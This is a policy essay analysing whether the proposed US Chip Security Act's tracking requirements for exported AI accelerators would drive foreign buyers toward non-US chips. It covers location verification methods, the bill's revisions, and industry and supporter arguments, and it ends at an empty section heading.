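# Does mandatory tracking of AI chips push buyers toward non-US accelerators?

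## Chip tracking, the export strategy and the claim in dispute

An AI accelerator is a chip for training and running AI models. Both tasks consist mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers, which an accelerator does quickly because it has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel, with fast memory next to them. The best-known accelerators are the data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) of Nvidia, an American company. An accelerator counts here as non-US if its designer has its headquarters outside the United States, regardless of where the chip is manufactured. The best-known non-US family is the Ascend series from Huawei, a Chinese company. A developer of advanced models needs thousands of accelerators, and Nvidia's most powerful ones cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

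The US government wants the rest of the world to build AI on American chips. Congress is also close to requiring that those chips be tracked after export, to stop smugglers from moving them to China. Industry groups say the two policies conflict, because a buyer who dislikes tracking can go to Huawei or another supplier not subject to the requirement. Supporters of the requirement answer that few buyers could or would switch. Much of the disagreement depends on details that both sides tend to skip, namely what tracking physically involves, what the law would require of a foreign buyer, and which of several predictions the industry groups are making.

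The buyers abroad include large cloud companies, many of them American, that run data centres in other countries and rent out the capacity. Others are neoclouds, younger companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. Several governments back national AI projects, and ordinary firms and universities buy smaller clusters for themselves. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a supply chain in which some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others from resellers, who get their stock from a few big distributors. The resellers are numerous, small and spread across the world, so a chip may change hands several times before it is installed.

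The United States has restricted sales of the strongest accelerators to China since October 2022, and it later extended the licence requirement to many other countries, partly because chips were reaching China through them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, decides on the licences. Current law contains no presumption of approval, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) cost estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The reasons for the restrictions are largely military. Chairman Brian Mast argues in the House Foreign Affairs Committee press release *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that advanced AI chips already drive events on the battlefield and shape how states would use nuclear weapons.

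An export licence governs the sale of a chip but does little to control where the chip goes afterwards. Avellar and Grunewald explain that, under current rules, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for a chip that a reseller passes on unless they knew the reseller meant to divert it. Diversion is the movement of a legally exported chip to a country or user that is not allowed to have it. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls diversion to China indisputable, though nobody knows the volume. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the smuggling at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026.

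### How tracking works

Chip tracking is any arrangement that lets the seller or the US government check where an exported chip is. The electronic kind, called location verification, uses the travel time of signals rather than GPS. A server at a known place (a landmark) sends the chip a challenge, which is an unpredictable random number. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key stored in its hardware and sends the result back. The server checks the signature to confirm that the response came from that chip, and measures how long the response took.

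The delay caps the distance. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server. It is probably a good deal closer, since cables do not run straight and every router on the way adds some time. These errors all push in one direction. They can make a chip look farther away than it is, and never nearer. (One exception deserves a mention: radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at close to 300,000 km per second, so a verifier who fears a smuggler with such a link should allow 1,500 km for the same delay.)

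Whether 1,000 km is precise enough depends on where the chip is supposed to be. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from the southern tip of Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out mainland China even on the cautious assumption. A data centre in Hanoi is harder to verify because the Chinese border is less than 150 km away. The server would have to be nearby and get a reply within about a millisecond. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a CSET figure that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which corresponds to a round trip of roughly a third of a millisecond. That is enough to tell most countries apart, but not two data centres in the same city.

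Such a check misses several kinds of diversion. A chip in a crate or warehouse cannot respond to challenges, so the method gives little visibility before a buyer installs the hardware, as Avellar and Grunewald note. A late or missing reply may mean that somebody has moved the chip, that the network was busy, or that a technician has switched the server off. A Chinese company may also use a chip at its licensed location by renting it over the internet. For these reasons, CSET treats location verification mainly as a source of leads and a way to raise smugglers' costs. It favours a central system of such checks, with physical inspections to follow up on anomalies, and recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

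The physical methods are older. In the on-site audit that Avellar and Grunewald outline, the data centre operator first hands over the export licence, a list of serial numbers, a rack plan and the shipping logs. Inspectors then visit and check the serial numbers on a random sample of machines against BIS's records. These audits are slow and expensive, and inspectors can be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas, with labels and serial-number stickers, to replace servers that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection.

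An inventory is the list an inspector checks a chip count against. BIS's existing export records show how many chips a customer has received over time, but not how many are in a given building today, and general record-keeping rules do not require exporters to fill that gap. BIS does require inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from one group, the Data Center Validated End Users, which are foreign data centres with advance approval to receive chips.

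Finally, in a company attestation, the operator periodically confirms that it can account for all its chips. This method costs the least and depends most on trust. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June 2026 version of the tracking bill, would accept attestations from companies headquartered in the United States, their subsidiaries, and other entities that Commerce judges reliable. The American company would have to certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. An American cloud company with its own data centre in Frankfurt or Osaka could presumably do this with its existing staff. A Malaysian neocloud would first have to persuade Commerce that it is reliable, and if it failed, it would face audits or electronic checks. The burden would therefore probably fall most heavily on the foreign-owned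 buyers whose loyalty to US chips is in question.

It is unclear which verification method foreign buyers would mind most. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as invasive and delay-based checks as not invasive, because nobody has to enter the building. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the electronic check as the toughest option on the list, relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review. Both descriptions are plausible. Inspectors leave after a visit, while location verification needs software that keeps responding to a server someone else controls, so a bank or a defence ministry might well prefer the inspector.

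### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2025. The original text would require Commerce, within 180 days of enactment, to mandate location verification on every covered chip before its export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Licence holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or showed signs of tampering. Commerce would also study stronger mechanisms for a second round. These included "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and ways to change how an illicitly acquired chip functions, which a foreign buyer could read as a remote off-switch.

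The flexible approach appeared as early as July 2025, when the U.S. House of Representatives published a draft substitute that listed on-site audits, inventories and company certifications among the acceptable mechanisms. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42 to 0, according to FastDemocracy's legislative tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee text at length and compares it with the original. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise and would like a stricter law, objects to nearly every change.

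| Provision | Introduced, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification on every covered chip | A mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern |
| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Permitted means | Software, firmware, hardware or physical devices, so long as they verify location | About four options, including audits or inventories and electronic checks; Commerce chooses |
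| Reports of diversion or tampering | Duty in force within 180 days | Final rule within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| After the study | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Record of each chip's location and user | Optional | Optional |

The permitted tracking methods matter more to buyers than the dates do. The bill as introduced would have required a working location check on every advanced accelerator sold abroad. Under the committee text, Commerce could decide that a periodic count of serial numbers was enough for a particular customer, whose chips would then need no location check. Rehman points out that "periodic" does not require inspectors to come unannounced, and an operator with notice can move chips. The method that burdens buyers least may therefore also catch the fewest smugglers.

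Huizenga's June 2026 text, which he offered as an amendment to the House version of the annual defence bill, goes further to reassure buyers. Commerce could vary the mechanism by region and company according to the risk of diversion, and its draft rules would have to explain how they apply in countries with data-protection or data-localisation laws. The list for study no longer includes workload checks or changes to a chip's functioning. A separate clause states that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a block on use outside a set area), or physical changes to the hardware for location checks. The clause does not forbid Commerce from requiring these, however, and a suspicious customer could point out that Commerce keeps whatever powers it has under other export-control law.

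Under the same amendment, Commerce would assess every year how competitive foreign accelerators are with American ones, and it could waive the tracking requirements altogether. To grant a waiver, Commerce would have to determine that tracking places an undue burden on US competitiveness and is inconsistent with national security interests. It would also have to find that other export-control powers have not dealt with the presence of a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips free of the requirement. Customer complaints alone would not meet that standard, since rival chips would have to exist in quantity. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

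The scheme is small by the standards of federal regulation. CBO expected the committee version to require the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at BIS and to cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Even within the industry, opinions have differed on whether it can work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, while Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical discussions that the company could implement them. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

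The bill has not become law, but it is close. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news item reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office, reported that the Senate's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) would probably include it along with two other chip measures. The NDAA is the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other measures, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class processors to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. By early December House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach all three. They needed one last approval, from Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, and he gave it on 3 December. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), a Political Wire item quoting Politico, also records his endorsement. Faisal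 reported the next day that leaders expected to release the combined text within days. Faisal describes the tracking requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the flexible approach has survived, though the clauses on kill switches and waivers could still change or drop out.

If the bill becomes law this month with the committee's deadline unchanged, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the first requirement. No foreign buyer has yet been subject to the mandate, so buyers have so far acted only in anticipation of it or in response to voluntary and contractual schemes such as Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require non-US neoclouds to use the software.

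### The strategy that tracking might undermine

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of the "American AI technology stack", meaning the chips, servers, cloud services, models and applications a country needs to use AI. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to create a programme in which groups of companies would propose complete packages for particular countries or regions. Federal agencies would back the chosen packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic support. Every package must still comply with US export controls. Commerce launched the American AI Exports Program that October and began by asking industry how it should work.

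The reasoning behind the order concerns buyers' habits as much as revenue. A country that builds its data centres around American accelerators trains its engineers on American software and will probably buy the next generation too, while one that starts with Huawei may be just as hard to win back. On this view, the United States risks losing future sales along with the first one, which explains why a modest compliance rule can provoke such a large argument.

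But supporters of this strategy also proposed tracking. The administration's AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips. When the House committee approved the bill, both Huizenga and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, presented it as a way to carry out that plan. The bill as introduced opens with the hope that American technology will be the foundation of the world's AI. It also suggests that better detection of smuggling could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger, faster shipments to more partner countries. The sponsors therefore share the industry's goal but disagree with the industry about how tracking would affect it.

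The export programme is also weak evidence of how buyers in general would react to tracking. Its typical customer is a government or state-backed project that gets American financing and political goodwill along with the chips. Such a customer may accept conditions that a private neocloud paying the market price would resent.

### What "driving buyers away" could mean

The warning that tracking will push customers to non-US accelerators can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often does not support another.

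Taken literally, the claim means that buyers will switch now. For example, a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur would read the new rule, cancel its order for Nvidia servers and install Huawei's instead. Such switching should be fairly easy to see, because there would be cancelled or redirected orders, rival chips arriving at foreign data centres, and buyers naming tracking as the reason. However annoyed buyers are, they cannot switch in large numbers unless rivals such as Huawei can make enough chips for export.

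A milder prediction is that buyers will hedge by adding a second supplier while they continue to buy from the first. Suppose a company that would have installed 100 racks of Nvidia servers installs those 100 and adds 10 racks of Ascend. Nvidia's sales figures would not show the change, but the American share of the company's racks would fall from 100 to about 91 per cent, and its engineers would learn to run a competing system. Evidence of hedging would be trial clusters, second-source contracts and spending on making software run on both kinds of chip. Large buyers do some of this anyway to get better prices and protect themselves against shortages, so hedging supports the claim only if there is reason to think tracking prompted it.

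The most serious prediction, and the hardest to test, is that buyers who object to tracking will fund rivals who win later. Foreign orders give a competitor revenue, larger production runs and customers who report faults. Some years later, its product would win on merit, even among buyers who don't mind tracking. The fact that almost nobody has switched by 2026 does not refute this prediction. But the mere possibility is not enough to support the argument, because no observation could count against it. The argument also needs an estimate of how much extra revenue tracking would send to the rival, compared with what the rival already earns at home. A few foreign orders may change very little for a company with a large protected domestic market, but they could decide whether a small firm without one survives.

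All three predictions are about what tracking adds, so the relevant comparison is between the same export controls with and without tracking. Foreign buyers of American chips have many complaints besides tracking. They need licences, which can be slow or refused, and some countries have faced quotas and outright bans. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes further complications from a single month, including a BIS rule and a reported demand from Nvidia. The rule, effective 19 November 2026, requires overseas data centres to have a licence to supply more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese-owned firms. Nvidia's reported demand is that neoclouds disclose their customers before they receive any chips. If a neocloud in Johor orders Ascend servers next spring, any of these could be the cause.

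A simple before-and-after comparison will not separate the effect of tracking from that of export limits, because the defence bill would introduce tracking together with new limits on sales to China. Better evidence would come from buyers who face the same licensing rules but different tracking conditions, or from buyers who turned down an American offer and said specifically why. Some tracking also exists without the Act. BIS can already inspect, validated data centres report their inventories, and Nvidia is imposing its own software by contract. For a neocloud that has accepted all this, the Act may add little beyond a legal penalty for non-compliance.

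The controls themselves may also change once tracking is in place. The expected reward in Huizenga's bill is easier and larger exports. CBO, however, expects enactment to increase the number of licences that BIS denies, although it gives no figure and thinks very few additional people and companies would incur penalties. Either change could outweigh buyers' feelings about being tracked, because American sellers' business would also depend on whether BIS uses the information to approve more sales or mainly to refuse them.

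## The case that a tracking mandate drives buyers away

The main industry argument against the Chip Security Act is that it would make foreign buyers trust American chips less. For example, a friendly country's digital ministry might be choosing accelerators for a national data centre. The American chips are the fastest on offer, but a US law obliges the seller to give Washington a way to check where they are, and the ministry has no say in what Washington might require next. Even if its officials found no flaw in the chips, they could be uneasy about having to defend the purchase in parliament. A Chinese vendor then offers a slower chip and advertises it as "tracking-free". Many ministries would still buy American, but some would split the order and a few would stop buying American chips. The vendor would spend the proceeds on better chips and software, and the American lead would be smaller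 by the next tender.

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), an American trade association, has argued for most of this chain. Its 80 members include chip designers, cloud providers and AI developers. In a September 2025 letter to congressional leaders of both parties, ITI (2025) warned that the bill would give China a "unique opportunity" to gain market share. Mike Flynn, a senior vice president at ITI, developed the point in *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, which DQIndia published in March 2026, the week before the House committee took up the bill. Other trade associations and two think tanks have argued for particular links, but they disagree about what buyers would have to fear.

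### Why a location rule might worry buyers

Flynn objects to the mandate more than to the technology. A chip company might well check the location of its own products for commercial reasons, such as detecting theft. But if the law requires the same check, he argues, the US government will appear to be deepening its control over the whole American AI stack. He expects the countries that should be America's core customers to then question whether the technology is secure, private and reliable.

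The trade association TechNet worries more about foreign governments than about individual buyers. It warns that officials abroad could interpret remote verification as giving the United States "ongoing technical visibility" into systems inside their borders. Even if the US government saw no user data, that perception could lead foreign governments to restrict American hardware or require locally controlled alternatives. Such a rule would do more damage than a lost tender, because it would apply to every buyer in the country, including those who would have accepted tracking.

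The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that tracking would create a real security risk as well as a perceived one. A location mechanism would give attackers another target, and sensitive American and allied systems use the same chips. An adversary who found a flaw could locate those chips, or perhaps disable them. The Center also expects the mechanism to require extra components, use more power and slow the chips somewhat, making them less attractive abroad. Its analysis covers the bill as introduced and overstates one provision. It concludes that manufacturers would "in effect" install a kill switch, but the clause it relies on only told officials to study ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips function.

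The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, has focused on whether the technology would work. In July 2025 it joined TechNet and others in a letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the letter asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. On 3 March 2026, SIA (2026) added that a rush to mandate "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine global trust in American chips. By this argument, buyers would lose confidence because the mechanism might be badly made. However, SIA's statement was about "on-chip mechanisms", and the House committee's later text allows audits and inventories, which put nothing on the chip.

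Allies' attitudes to American weapons offer a possible parallel. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have backed away from or reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet, partly over concern about US control through embedded software. An ally with that concern about its fighter jets may well have it about its data centres too. But CSIS also lists rising costs and a desire for strategic autonomy among the reasons, so the case does not show how much the software alone contributed. A fighter also depends on its supplier for parts and updates throughout its life, while a chip keeps running whatever the result of a location check. CSIS and a second think tank also cite the Clipper chip, a 1993 design from the US National Security Agency that encrypted calls but gave the government a way to decrypt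 them. The market rejected it.

The direct cost of electronic checks is too small to drive anyone away. CSIS reports an estimate of under $1 million for the firmware update, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers, compared with more than $500 million to design a leading accelerator. If the network served only 100,000 chips, the higher estimate would be $125 per chip per year, for hardware that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Compliance staff, audits and legal advice would add to this, and CSIS gives no total for them. Still, a buyer who left over tracking would almost certainly have reasons other than price.

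### What rivals could gain

ITI wrote in a 2025 letter that there are "strong indications" that the bill would let Chinese chipmakers market their products as tracking-free. The letter does not describe those indications or quote any advertisement. By March 2026, Flynn was stating flatly that Chinese companies would do this. The prediction is plausible because the slogan would cost nothing and the chips would be free of US-mandated tracking. A lack of such advertising so far would be weak evidence against the prediction, because there is no mandate yet.

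*Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms* (Durdu, 2025), a commentary for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, connects the bill with Chinese regulators' allegations of "backdoors" in Nvidia's H20 chip. It is political commentary and offers no evidence that talk of backdoors would persuade a purchasing manager in Jakarta or Riyadh. Such a buyer would also have to consider what the Chinese government might do with Chinese chips. TechNet acknowledges that concerns about Chinese technology remain high in some places and argues only that uncertainty about US rules would complicate the decision.

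CSIS expects much of the benefit to go elsewhere. It names France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel as countries whose companies could present themselves as neutral, even if their products were no better. This would weaken ITI's national security argument, because sales lost to a French or Israeli designer would hurt American companies without helping Huawei. CSIS does not name an accelerator from any of these countries that a buyer could order instead of Nvidia's.

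The last step in the argument is that US chipmakers would lose their lead if they lost sales. Flynn told the Senate Banking Committee in June (*Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, 2026) that about three-quarters of the US semiconductor industry's sales in 2023 were abroad, and that companies put much of this revenue back into research and manufacturing at home. The figure includes every kind of chip and every foreign market, so it greatly overstates the sales that tracking could put at risk. Even if a mandate caused the whole industry to lose 5 per cent of its foreign sales, total sales would fall by less than 4 per cent. ITI does not estimate how many sales would be lost.

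Software is the most plausible way that a small loss of customers could have large consequences. Programmers write AI software for the chips they have, and the more software exists for one company's chips, the harder it is for a rival to win customers. A buyer who switches suppliers takes some engineers along and gives the rival's software more users. Flynn adds that chips, cloud services and models are interdependent, so a rule aimed at one affects the others. The software effect is slow, though, and occurs only if the customers who leave are numerous or skilled enough to improve the rival's software.

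ITI's letter also cites a report that China is seeking to triple its output of AI chips, and calls the surge "a direct reaction" to US export controls. If so, the controls caused the growth before any tracking mandate existed, and any extra harm from tracking has yet to be shown.

### The objection to workload verification

Critics have a stronger case against checks on what a chip is computing, or "workload verification", than against location checks. A location check gives the verifier a machine's rough location, which the seller usually knew already from the delivery address. A workload report could show that a bank has begun training its own model, or that a defence ministry's cluster has been busy every night for a month. Even crude measurements, such as how many chips are working together and for how long, could reveal a large training run without exposing any of the data.

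In his March article, Flynn noted that the latest version of the bill raised the possibility of requiring such methods. He argued that even alluding to a duty to report customers' tasks to the US government would worsen privacy and security concerns in friendly markets. Proposals from Washington think tanks gave this concern some basis. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points to two reports from January 2024. In one, RAND suggested chips that need their licence renewed after a limited amount of processing, and chips that can communicate only with certain others. In the other, the Center for a New American Security proposed that users report processing data to the manufacturer.

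Congress has since moved away from workload checks. Huizenga's June amendment removed them from the list of measures to study but did not ban them. A ban would answer Flynn's objection and barely weaken enforcement against smuggling, because an investigator looking for a missing chip needs to know where it is more than what it is computing.

Representative Foster, who supports the bill, plans to introduce a stricter one in the new year, Newsroom America reports. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip could not connect until someone had verified the licence. That is close to the off-switch critics have warned about. A data centre that opens in 2027 will probably keep its chips for several years, so a careful buyer has to consider what Congress may add later. Foster's plan is better evidence for the industry's argument about control than anything in the current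 bill.

### What ITI concedes

Flynn accepts that companies have "valid commercial reasons" to verify location, and he calls allies' fears about the security, privacy and reliability of American technology "unfounded". He made both concessions in March and repeated them in the Senate. ITI also describes the American products as the higher-performing ones, so a buyer who left out of suspicion would end up with slower computing. ITI is therefore claiming that foreign buyers would misread a government mandate and that enough of them would act on the mistake.

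These concessions do not refute the argument, because a mistaken belief can still lose a sale. But they do affect the remedy. If the fears are unfounded, strict limits in the statute, a published method or an independent verifier might calm them, and the sellers are well placed to explain the facts. If the Center for Cybersecurity Policy is right that the mechanism would make chips less secure, reassurance would be misleading, and the engineering would have to change. Opponents of the bill often make both arguments, though the two differ on whether the buyer is wrong.

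Critics' alternatives also suggest that compulsion is a large part of the problem. ITI's 2025 letter asked Congress to support a study of location verification, while CSIS proposes giving trusted companies easier access to American technology in return for voluntary verification. Both ideas assume that a fair number of buyers could tolerate being checked on terms they had agreed to. Neither source reports whether buyers say they would object to the same check if the law required it.

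### Sellers as witnesses

The trade associations represent companies that sell chips or depend on chip sellers. Their members' sales staff hear customers' complaints directly, which is a good reason to listen to them. But these companies also have an interest in avoiding new duties and liabilities, and a seller earns as much from a chip that later reaches China as from one that doesn't. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

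ITI's letter and article, TechNet's statement and the Center's analysis name no buyer who has turned down an American accelerator because of tracking. No foreign buyer has yet faced the mandate, though, and suppliers seldom identify unhappy customers in public. The four documents could still have described a tender that excluded trackable equipment, or said how many customers had raised the issue, without naming anyone.

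Flynn's examples concern software and cloud services rather than chips. In March he mentioned governments that are replacing American software with open-source alternatives and others that have banned some American software from official use. In the Senate he cited a European Union proposal to assess reliance on foreign cloud services, which he attributed to fear of an American "kill switch". A cloud provider can cut off a customer because it runs the machines, but a company that has sold an accelerator outright can't do the same unless someone builds in a way to disable it. The examples show that distrust of American technology is real and widespread, but it arose without a chip-tracking law. That distrust might make buyers more sensitive to tracking, or tracking might add little to it. Flynn also offers a competing explanation for lost customers in his testimony, where he warns that real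 or perceived delays in export licensing could make foreign customers reconsider the American AI stack.

SIA claims that the mandates may be infeasible, but Foster, who spoke privately with Nvidia, recalls its representatives' reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". As a cosponsor he has an interest in the answer, but his account is credible. Transformer reports that a developer has already demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the necessary cryptographic key is already in the hardware. SIA also speaks for other chip companies, however, which may find the task harder than Nvidia would. TechNet and CSIS add that some data centres have no outside connection, for security reasons. Their chips could not reply to a server, so Commerce would have to rely on audits or another method from the bill's list. Foster's account also only bears on whether tracking can work,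 and Nvidia could be certain that it does and still fear that customers would hate it.

Nvidia has been less direct in public than its trade association. CSIS found that Nvidia, AMD and Intel had neither openly opposed nor endorsed the bill. In August 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, Nvidia said they contained no kill switches or backdoors and argued that both were a bad idea. Transformer points out that the bill requires neither, and that delay-based location checks work without them. It suggests that Nvidia still sees backdoors and tracking as the same commercial problem, because either could make overseas customers lose trust in the company.

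In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony for the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December, Huang (2026) said that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, but he named no bill and did not predict that tracking would send customers to rivals. He said that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's job is to comply fully. He also presented Fleet Intelligence as a tool against smuggling and committed the company to sharing information with the US government. Huang was under heavy pressure over smuggling at the time, which may explain why he did not argue with the senators about tracking. But a foreign customer who reads the statement may see less difference than Flynn does between a check by the seller and a check by the US government.

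Huang came closer to the industry's argument under questioning, when he said that not all customers or countries would necessarily accept Fleet Intelligence (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He also argued that American companies should be free to compete abroad with older generations of chips if the government permits the sales, a position that Senator Katie Britt called "totally unacceptable". His remark about acceptance is the closest thing to evidence from a company that has offered buyers a tracking tool. As reported, though, he named no customer or country and did not say whether those who refuse would buy elsewhere. The remark also fits poorly with ITI's distinction between commercial and government tracking, since Fleet Intelligence is a commercial product.

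Huang's record on this subject is another reason for caution. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he reversed this position at the hearing. He told senators that the final users are often not Nvidia's own customers, because its chips pass through computer makers and other intermediaries. If Nvidia has trouble identifying who ends up with its chips, it may also have trouble predicting how those users would react to tracking.

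Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for certain non-US cloud providers is probably more informative. The company has evidently judged that it can impose the software on some of its foreign customers and still sell to them. That does not prove Nvidia thinks tracking is harmless. The analyst Nick Patience reads the decision as a response to political pressure, which may have left the company little choice.

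## The case that a tracking mandate keeps or widens the market

Supporters of the Chip Security Act accept that foreign buyers look elsewhere when Washington makes American chips hard to get, but they think refused licences drive away far more buyers than tracking would. A cloud company in Kuala Lumpur that can't get American chips has to find another supplier. If the chips only have to confirm now and then that they are still in Malaysia, the company can keep buying them, and it is better off if tracking persuades Washington to approve more sales.

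The bill's backers give this argument different weight. In *The Chip Security Act* (2025), the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, calls the bill essential to the "aggressive diffusion" of the American AI stack. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, also says that tracking would increase exports. FDD Action, which is affiliated with the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues mainly from security. Its *Action Alert* (2026) focuses on smuggling and on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reportedly trained a model on smuggled Nvidia chips. Early support in Congress also focused on smuggling. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling China new bill*, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, described location verification as a way to stop it.

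### Tracking as a substitute for refusing licences

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that BIS has two options when it cannot see where chips go. It can restrict sales to every country with a smuggling problem, which hurts honest buyers there and increases demand for Chinese chips, or it can approve the sales and accept that some chips will be smuggled. If BIS could detect diversion, it could approve more sales and go after the smugglers separately.

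Suppose, for illustration, that officials expect smugglers to divert 10 per cent of the chips sold to a certain country, and will accept losing no more than 2,000 chips. They can then license only 20,000. If tracking deterred enough smugglers to cut the rate to 2 per cent, officials could license 100,000 at the same risk.

However, better information could also reduce sales. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview, CSET's Jacob Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg and says it matters a great deal whether 50 or 90 per cent of it is hidden. If the officials in the example assumed a diversion rate of 5 per cent, they would license 40,000 chips. If tracking then showed that the true rate was 10 per cent, they would have reason to halve that number. Feldgoise expects tracking to deter some smuggling but says nobody can know how much.

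Officials' tolerance for losses may also fall. Opening the December hearing with Huang, Senator Tim Scott said that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He was equally angry about Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A location check cannot detect remote use, so a senator who shares his view might oppose larger sales to those countries even if every chip stayed where it was installed.

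Much therefore depends on whether anyone has promised buyers easier licensing in return for tracking, and the main documents contain no binding promise. The June 2026 text of the U.S. House bill requires Commerce to report to Congress within 210 days of enactment and to include "any recommendations" for more flexible controls on chips with tracking. Commerce could meet that requirement by recommending nothing, and even a favourable recommendation would not change the rules. Later reports on stronger mechanisms have a similar clause. Tracking, by contrast, is mandatory within a year unless Commerce waives the requirement.

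The sponsors have been more optimistic in their letters than in the bill. On 20 March 2026, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Huizenga wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that new methods against diversion would help American companies to "open new markets" (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, 2026). They asked Lutnick to start requiring technical measures before the bill passes, but did not ask him to ease licensing at the same time.

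The closest thing to official backing from the administration is the AI Action Plan's recommendation to explore location verification. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, has confirmed that this work is under way. ITI reads the recommendation as a proposal for a study, which seems more accurate, since officials can explore a method without requiring it. The passage is also about enforcement and doesn't offer foreign buyers easier licensing in exchange for being tracked.

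Congress could easily write a firm commitment, modelled on the advance approval that Data Center Validated End Users already get. It could promise any buyer whose chips pass the checks that BIS will presume approval of the next order or decide on it by a deadline. Under the current text, buyers would bear the burden of tracking from the start with no guarantee of the benefit, and CBO expects licence denials to rise.

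Some obstacles to exports also have little to do with smuggling. An April 2026 Bloomberg article, summarised in CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), examined how staff shortages, licensing bottlenecks and shifting policy at BIS could slow chip exports. The Action Fund replies that tracking would let BIS concentrate its limited resources. That is plausible for investigations, but BIS staff would also have to write the tracking rules and look into the alerts.

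The politics behind the bill make an automatic bargain even less likely. American Compass, a conservative think tank, describes a letter asking congressional leaders to keep three chip measures in the final defence bill, including the AI Overwatch Act's limits on sales to China. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) also presents its provisions as national security tools. Backers can consistently want fewer sales to China and more to Malaysia. But if tracking becomes law and licensing stays tight, many of them will already have what they wanted most, and foreign buyers will have little leverage to get licensing loosened.

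### How much a buyer would give up

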